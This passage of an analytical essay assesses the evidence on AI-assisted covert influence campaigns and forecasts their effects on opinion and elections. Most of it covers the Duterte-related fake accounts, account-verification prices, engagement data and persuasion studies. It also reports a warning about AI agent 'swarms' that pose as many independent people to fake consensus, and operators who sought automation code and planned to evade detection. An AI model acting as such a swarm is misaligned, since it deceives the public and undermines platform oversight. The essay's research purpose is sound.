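The pro-Duterte case followed the former president's arrest in March 2025, when the Philippine authorities sent him to the International Criminal Court over killings in his war on drugs. *Fake accounts drove praise of Duterte and now target Philippines election* (TimesLIVE, 2025), a Reuters report, describes an analysis by Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells software for finding fake accounts. Cyabra examined 1,890 X profiles that had discussed the arrest and classed about a third as fake. These accounts wrote more than 1,300 of the roughly 5,500 posts and comments, and drew just over 7,000 likes, comments and shares, about five each.

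Cyabra also reported 11.8 million "potential" views, an estimate of how many views the posts could have had. That is almost 1,700 times the number of reactions. Cyabra's *Fake Profiles Swarmed Philippines Elections* gives the same totals. In separate samples of profiles discussing the elections, the company classed 37 to 45 percent as fake, with fake accounts on all sides of politics.

The Reuters report does not give an error rate for Cyabra's software, and devoted supporters who repost slogans all day are easy to mistake for fake accounts. Cyabra usually finds that 7 to 10 percent of online conversation about divisive subjects is fake, and it classed 16 percent of accounts discussing Romania's cancelled 2024 election as fake. The Philippine share was unusually high by comparison, unless the software makes more mistakes with Filipino users.

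The study of the arrest covered only X, which was not the main source of false claims. *Duterte arrest sparks disinformation surge spinning tales in his favor*, by the Philippine fact-checking group Vera Files, found that 73 percent of the false claims appeared on Facebook, 43 percent on TikTok and 17 percent on X. GIJN recounts that on the day of the arrest, the reporter Cristina Chi found at least 200 Facebook accounts and pages posting identical text that called the arrest a kidnapping.

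Neither finding is evidence that a language model wrote the posts. Cyabra used AI to detect the accounts, and the Reuters report does not describe the accounts as using it. Identical text suggests that the posts were not written by a model, since a model can easily reword a post for each account. In The Influence Industry Project's *Influence Campaigns in the Philippines*, the journalist Regine Cabato describes a return to cruder methods than those of 2019. That year, a troll farm employee told her that platforms' enforcement had forced staff to customise their messages. She attributes the change partly to weaker enforcement by Facebook. She found AI used elsewhere, including in pro-Duterte images of monuments that do not exist and in a formulaic, apparently AI-written script behind false reports of mass resignations in the military and police.

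Nobody has shown that the fake accounts changed opinion of Duterte. A Manila political analyst told Reuters that the false claims were winning support for the kidnapping story, but cited no measurement. In February 2025, 51 percent of Filipinos told SWS that Duterte should be held accountable for the drug war killings, and in May a Pulse Asia poll found that 63 percent trusted him. Vera Files published both figures in an opinion column, but the questions are too different to show a change. An arrest can also win sympathy for a politician without fake accounts.

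In the elections, the Marcos and Duterte slates each won five of the 12 Senate seats, and liberal opponents of both families won the other two. Both sides had campaigns, so the effects could have cancelled out, as Bartels suggested for ordinary campaigning. The result is equally consistent with the campaigns having had no effect.

Open advertising differs from covert influence campaigns, whether or not AI makes the advertisements, because voters can see who paid. Facebook's public records show that Camille Villar, a candidate whom both families endorsed, spent 25 million pesos on advertisements in the three months before the vote, but they do not show payments to influencers or troll accounts. In 2022 the liberal candidate Leni Robredo spent the most on Facebook advertisements but lost to Marcos, who had no recorded spending there. Some advertisers fall between the two categories by posing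 as news outlets, and a Philippine investigation estimated that they spent more than 48 million pesos.

### What fake accounts cost, and the warning about swarms

Most platforms require new users to enter a code sent by text message, which should make it expensive to create thousands of accounts. Vendors with large stocks of SIM cards get around this check by receiving the code and passing it on to the buyer. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*, tracked the daily price of this service in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. It used a year of prices from four vendors, according to The Jerusalem Post.

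Euronews (2025) reports that verifying one account cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in Britain and $0.26 in the United States. Prices were much higher in Japan and Australia, which have stricter rules on SIM cards. At the American price, verifying 10,000 accounts would cost $2,600. That is less than half of $7,600, the lowest average payment to a single influencer that Gaw and colleagues estimated for Philippine candidates in 2022. The comparison leaves out the work of running the accounts and hiding that they are connected, but it suggests that an existing audience is worth far more to a campaign than a new account.

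The researchers at the University of Cambridge, which runs the public price index, also looked at account prices on eight major platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. According to FeedBagel's summary of the study, prices for Telegram and WhatsApp accounts rose by an average of 12 percent, which is only about three cents at American prices. Political demand is a plausible explanation, since recipients on these apps can often see a sender's country code, which makes local numbers valuable. But fraudsters may also be busier around elections.

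If accounts and text are both cheap, the remaining cost is paying staff to keep hundreds of invented people consistent and active. A 2026 article in *Science* warned that AI could remove this cost too. It described "swarms" of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate with one another, learn from users' responses and join online communities with little human supervision. These swarms could create a false consensus by appearing to be many independent people who agree. Campaigners would then have a new way to exploit the effects of perceived popularity that Morales and others studied.

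Some operators have taken steps in this direction. Those behind the data centre campaign asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and they planned to avoid detection by using backup accounts and keeping the accounts' activity separate. But their campaign had almost no audience. Nimmo's point about distribution is the main objection to the warning, because even a thousand convincing characters need an audience. OpenAI also thought that its two October 2026 cases closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier.

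This objection is weaker for future campaigns than for those already exposed. Agents could gain an audience by joining existing groups, as human infiltrators do, and a few false members might be enough to make a small group of friends seem united. But friends who know each other offline could expose the agents by asking questions that an invented person cannot answer. The strongest evidence for the warning would be a swarm that kept real people's attention for months, and none of OpenAI's cases comes close to that.

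### Why low engagement is weak evidence

OpenAI sees only the operators who use its models, and it catches only some of them. A careful operator can run an open model on their own computer, where no company can read the prompts. Linvill observed that the Russian operators' use of ChatGPT to save work had helped get them caught. Careless operators may therefore be overrepresented among the exposed campaigns, and they may also be worse at attracting an audience.

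Banning accounts or refusing requests does not necessarily stop a campaign. After OpenAI banned the High Five accounts, the operators tried several times to return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions a banned operator whom Anthropic, a rival AI company, later caught using its models. CyberScoop reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT had refused to help a user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Weeks later, the same user's requests indicated that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The campaign was part of a much larger Chinese effort to silence critics, which OpenAI discovered through one account.

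Engagement figures can also overstate or understate a campaign's audience. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a Chinese operation called Sneer Review whose operators wrote both the posts and the replies to them, so some of the apparent audience was the operation itself. Most real readers, on the other hand, never like or reply to what they see. A post can also influence people through other accounts. An account from one Chinese cluster, which OpenAI rated Category 1, shared a cartoon that showed Marcos taking drugs, while an account from a second operation shared a video on the same theme. Pro-Duterte influencers spread a deepfake of Marcos allegedly using drugs, according to Cabato, and a count of the Chinese accounts' likes would not include the influencers' followers.

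Platforms could settle some of these questions with their own records, and they used to share more of those records. Renée DiResta, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that the observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform removals between 2019 and 2024. In October 2022 Twitter gave researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted that year's American midterms. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84 percent) had no likes, although one had 31,303 engagements.

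X largely stopped sharing such information after Elon Musk bought the company, and political pressure led to the observatory's closure. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let researchers track public Facebook posts. Cuts in American funding affected the Manila office of Internews, a non-profit that supported research on Philippine influence operations. TikTok reported removing a million accounts and three networks before the 2025 Philippine elections but did not reveal whom they had supported.

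The data centre case illustrates the loss. Nearly three months after OpenAI's report, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200 had posted about AI and energy. It did not report how much engagement those 200 received or what the rest had done. Linvill reconstructed some of the activity and found essentially no audience. DiResta points out that politicians were already blaming 200,000 Chinese accounts for opposition to data centres, and that OpenAI and X both have a stake in that debate. She is defending work she used to do, but the 2022 figures support her view that independent access is useful.

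Low engagement is still some evidence against large effects. Twitter found the 2022 networks through its own investigations, not through operators' use of a chatbot, and most of their posts also drew little or no engagement. A campaign that persuaded millions through ordinary posts would probably leave some trace, such as popular accounts or imitators, but one that slightly shifted what a few hundred thousand readers thought other people believed might leave none.

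## From the evidence to forecasts of AI-driven persuasion

Nobody has measured what years of campaigning by AI-run accounts would do to a country's opinions. A forecast has to combine rough figures from separate studies, and a simple formula makes the assumptions visible:

lasting shift = share reached × monthly effect × (1 − share cancelled) ÷ (1 − monthly retention)

The share reached is the fraction of the public who notice the campaign's messages in a given month. This may be far smaller than one would expect from the number of posts. The monthly effect is the rise in support among those people, in percentage points, just after they see the messages. The share cancelled is the part of that rise that rival campaigns, news reports and friends undo. Retention is measured over one month. The result is the level at which support stops rising even if the campaign continues.

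Suppose a campaign reaches 10 percent of adults each month and raises support among them by 2 points, and opponents cancel half of the gain. It then adds 0.10 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1 points a month to support in the whole population. The total depends on how much of each month's gain lasts:

| Monthly retention | Shift after one year | Lasting shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.17 points | 0.17 points |
| 0.8 | 0.47 points | 0.5 points |
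| 0.9 | 0.72 points | 1 point |
| 0.95 | 0.92 points | 2 points |

In a country of 40 million adults, raising retention from 0.4 to 0.9 increases the number of extra supporters from about 67,000 to 400,000.

The other inputs are uncertain too. Reaching 10 percent of adults would be a great success for most of the bot networks that investigators have exposed, though not for the largest Philippine influencers. The assumed 2-point shift may also be too high. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a scale from 0 to 100 in about six minutes. But those points are not a percentage of voters, and the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot. No study measures how much of a covert campaign's effect opponents cancel, so the assumption that they cancel half is a guess.

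The monthly effect also depends on who sees the messages. Economists often use a persuasion rate, the share of people who change their minds among those who saw a message and did not already agree with it. A rate of 4 percent produces a gain of 2 points in an audience where half already agree, but only 0.4 points where 90 percent do. Estimates of the rate depend heavily on how many people are assumed to have seen the message. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of how rhetoric that assigns blame affects donations, estimates a persuasion rate of 0.94 percent if the rhetoric reached everyone in a county, and about 9.45 percent if it reached a tenth of them.

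### How fast effects fade

The figure of 0.4 comes from experiments with single conversations, such as those by Hackenburg and colleagues. Nobody has measured retention of 0.9 for a whole campaign. Retention that high is more plausible if people start following the campaign's influencers and keep seeing their posts.

The formula assumes that effects fade at a constant rate, but newer evidence suggests they don't. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a follow-up survey of 2,782 people in September 2026, typically ten months after their original conversations. The average effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 14 percent remained. If 60 percent of the effect had disappeared every month, almost nothing would have been left. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of newspaper opinion pieces that found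 a similar pattern, with the effect halving within ten days and then holding for up to a month.

A better version of the formula would let effects fade quickly at first and slowly later. Suppose 40 percent of an effect survives the first month, and 89 percent of what is left survives each month after that. About 14 percent then remains after ten months, as in the follow-up. With the same 0.1 points a month, the lasting shift is

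0.1 × (1 + 0.4 ÷ 0.11) ≈ 0.46 points.

That is almost three times the estimate based on constant retention of 0.4. The follow-up's interval is wide, from 0.4 to 3.3 points, and the lasting shift could be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.93 points. The calculation also uses fading rates from long conversations, and the effect of a post read in five seconds may disappear sooner.

The other main assumption is that every month's messages work as well as the first month's. Baum and colleagues tested repetition in 2017 by having some respondents read a short Fox News article against legalising marijuana in one weekly survey, while others read one in each of two surveys. They found no reliable sign that two articles did more than one, but the test was very imprecise. The effect of two could have been anything from 5.9 times the effect of one in the same direction to 4.6 times in the opposite direction.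 The researchers think a second exposure probably adds less than the first. If so, the formula overstates what a long campaign on a single subject can achieve, though operators could change the subject.

For a campaign whose audience size is known, retention is the largest source of uncertainty. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.9 multiplies the result by six, while doubling the reach or removing all opposition doubles it. Reach may matter more, though, for differences between campaigns. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* notes that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

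### Which terms AI could change

AI has made messages cheaper to write, but finding an audience is still expensive. Chen and colleagues estimated that each conversation with their political chatbot would cost $3.68, with about 5 cents for running the model and nearly all the rest for advertisements to find people willing to talk.

AI has a clearer advantage in how much it persuades each person it reaches, but that advantage depends on the format. In the contest with expert humans, the AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and the elite debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A bot's comment under a news story has room for at most one claim, so AI's advantage is probably smallest in the kind of message that bot campaigns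 use most.

Rival campaigns with equally good models may cancel out much of each other's effort, but the same study raises the possibility that AI companies could tilt these contests by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Opponents can also warn the public. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who received a strong warning about a chatbot's political bias rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive than others did.

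There is little evidence that AI's effects last longer than those of human persuaders. Ten months after the conversations, the AI had kept 14 percent of its effect and the humans 5 percent, but the humans' remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. AI could raise retention more by keeping people in touch with an invented character for months, since each new conversation would renew the effect. In the covert chatbot experiment, Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.099 standard deviations among participants who had discussed the economy with the chatbot in the day before the final survey, compared with 0.034 overall. This suggests that the effect may fade quickly without renewal, though people who discussed the economy that day may have differed from the others in ways that explain some of the gap.

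### Why polls can miss an effect that decides an election

Suppose researchers randomly divide people into two groups, show a campaign to one and then ask both whether they support a policy. By the usual standards, they accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. The number of people they need in each group is

2 × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²,

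where *p* is the initial level of support and *d* is the shift they want to detect. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the two standards. If support starts at 50 percent, detecting a 1-point shift takes 2 × 0.25 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01², or about 39,000 people per group. Detecting the 0.17-point shift from the worked example takes about 1.4 million.

Interviewing the same people before and after the campaign cuts the required sample sizes by about 80 percent, to roughly 7,500 and 270,000 per group, if their earlier and later answers are very closely correlated (0.9). The second figure is still far larger than an ordinary survey. Testing whether effects build up is also hard. Baum and colleagues calculated that they would need between 11,000 and 33,000 respondents to show that two articles had more effect than one, even if the second worked as well as the first.

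A study can find no effect even when a campaign has changed enough votes to decide a close election. Donald Trump won Michigan in 2016 by about 0.2 points. If 0.17 percent of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by about 0.3 points. Velez and colleagues estimated that their covert chatbot changed support for a monthly basic income by 1 point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. That range includes both no effect and effects large enough to decide many elections.

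This argument shows only that a small effect is possible. Bad weather or a candidate's late mistake can also shift a result by a fraction of a point, and a campaigner usually can't know in advance which election will be that close. The surveys and experiments are better at ruling out large effects. Eady and colleagues, for example, could rule out a gain for Trump of more than about 0.8 points among American Twitter users.

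### Rough ranges by outcome

The ranges below are for a well-funded, year-long campaign of AI-run accounts in a country with competing news sources. The confidence figure is the estimated chance that the average effect of such a campaign falls inside the range. These figures are judgements based on the studies, not statistical intervals.

| Outcome | Rough range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a well-known candidate or party | 0 to 0.5 points | 80% |
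| Opinion on an unfamiliar issue | 0 to 2 points | 60% |
| Attention: online discussion of a topic | 0 to 20% more on the day of a push, almost none a week later | 70% |
| Willingness to speak: posts by the side the bots oppose | 0 to 20% fewer while the bots are active | 50% |
| Trust in elections or the news | 0 to 1 point lower | 50% |
| Turnout | 0.3 points lower to 0.3 points higher | 70% |

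The formula gives the upper limits for opinion. The limit for a candidate assumes that the campaign reaches 20 percent of adults and moves them by 1 point a month, that opponents cancel half of this effect, and that retention is 0.8. The shift after a year is then just under 0.5 points. For an unfamiliar issue, the monthly effect is 3 points, close to the effect of campaign contact in American ballot measures, and opponents cancel only a quarter. The shift after a year is then about 2 points.

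Both ranges would be too low for a government that also controls television. In Russia in 1999, access to one independent channel cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points.

The formula suits attention poorly because gains in attention fade almost completely before they can accumulate from month to month. In the American experiment with small news outlets, a first-day rise of 19.4 percent had disappeared by the sixth day. Reach is also hard to define, since one newspaper story about a fake trend can bring the topic to people who never saw the bots' posts. Attention is also limited, so a campaign that draws it to one issue takes some of it from others.

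In a spiral of silence, each person who stays quiet makes others more likely to do the same, so the effect on willingness to speak can jump once the number of critics passes some level, instead of rising steadily with the number of people reached. The range is based mainly on Venezuela, where tweets about Maduro rose 33 percent after Twitter closed his bots. The range's upper limit is lower because other events that autumn may explain part of the rise.

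Two rival bot campaigns may offset each other's effect on votes, but both can make people doubt what they read, so their effects on trust add up rather than cancel. People can also lose trust after hearing about bots without seeing any, so the effect extends beyond a campaign's audience. A decade of 3G expansion lowered confidence in governments by about 2.5 points, and a single campaign should do much less. The forecast range could overstate the loss of trust if people move their trust to better sources, as readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* partly did.

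A campaign's effect on turnout matters only if it lasts until election day. A total effect close to zero can also be the sum of opposite effects on the two sides, which would matter to a campaign. This may have happened with Acronym's advertisements in 2020. The range does not cover threats, which could stop many more people from voting.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some early warnings were too vague to check for accuracy. *Artificial Influence* (2023) suggested that personalised AI persuasion could change mass opinion over short periods, but the passage didn't specify when this might happen or how large the change might be.

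In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that fears about AI's effect on elections are overblown given the evidence. They quote warnings about the 2024 elections that predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and elections that "get screwed up". Nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote in the 2023–24 election cycle.

The predictions of disaster were wrong, as far as anyone can tell. None of the operations that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 spread much beyond the accounts running them. That December, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election over a suspected covert campaign on TikTok, but the allegations mainly concerned coordinated accounts and paid influencers, not AI. There could still have been shifts of a few tenths of a point, which nobody had the means to detect.

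The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a group of experts, concluded in February 2026 that AI systems can change people's beliefs in experiments, but that there was little systematic evidence that manipulation by AI was widespread or effective in the real world. Only about 1 percent of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-made, although this leaves out AI text that nobody recognised. The experts thought that the risks could rise sharply as training improved and people came to depend on AI, or could level off because persuasion is harder outside the laboratory, but they gave no probabilities.

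Part of that assessment soon went out of date. The experts wrote that AI was often at least as persuasive as people without expertise, and that it could match experts in writing static text. Within months, researchers reported that AI had also beaten champion debaters in live written conversations.

Forecasts of reach, by contrast, have been too high. Velez and colleagues expected nearly every participant in their covert group to see an argument about basic income, but 40 percent never did. They estimate that without the economic news and prompts they added, reaching the 60 percent who did would have taken 11 more weeks.

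The clearest numerical forecasts concerned OpenAI's own risk ratings. A survey that ran from November 2024 to January 2025 asked whether OpenAI would report a system with a "High" persuasion risk by the end of 2025. The median probability among its 421 respondents was 40 percent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Most respondents worked or studied in AI and were unusually worried about its dangers. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability for the same question was 15 percent.

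Nobody can say which forecast was better, because OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and the survey's organisers had to leave the question unresolved. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the company chose to deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

The same respondents were fairly accurate about most technical benchmarks but less accurate about public opinion. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6 percent did. This is one question in one survey, but it concerns the standard measure of agenda-setting. The error suggests that people who follow AI closely may overestimate how fast it changes what the public worries about.

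### Questions that data could settle

A useful forecast question needs an exact threshold and a data source that no single company can withdraw. The four questions below would test different terms in the formula, and each has a rough starting probability. The first three should be void if nobody publishes a suitable study by the end of 2028.

1. Will the next preregistered experiment to measure the effect of a political conversation with an AI at least six months later, with 5,000 or more participants, find that at least 25 percent of the initial effect remains? The recent follow-up found 14 percent after about ten months. Starting probability: 15 percent.

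2. Will a randomised experiment with at least 20,000 people find that three monthly doses of a political message move opinion at least twice as far as the final dose alone, measured straight after that dose? Constant retention of 0.4 predicts 1.56 times the effect and retention of 0.9 predicts 2.71 times, so the result would help to choose between them. Starting probability: 15 percent.

3. Will a field experiment with covert AI persuasion that lasts at least three months move political opinion by 0.1 standard deviations or more? Eight weeks of it produced 0.034. Starting probability: 15 percent.

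4. By the end of 2027, will an AI company, government or academic team publish evidence of an influence operation that reached Category 5 or higher on the Breakout Scale mainly through text, images or video made with AI? Russia's Dark Clark operation reached Category 5, but its operators used AI mostly for internal reports. Starting probability: 35 percent.

The answer to the last question depends on what investigators find as well as what operators do, because an undiscovered operation would count as a "no". A "yes" would reflect how far a story spread, not how many people believed it.
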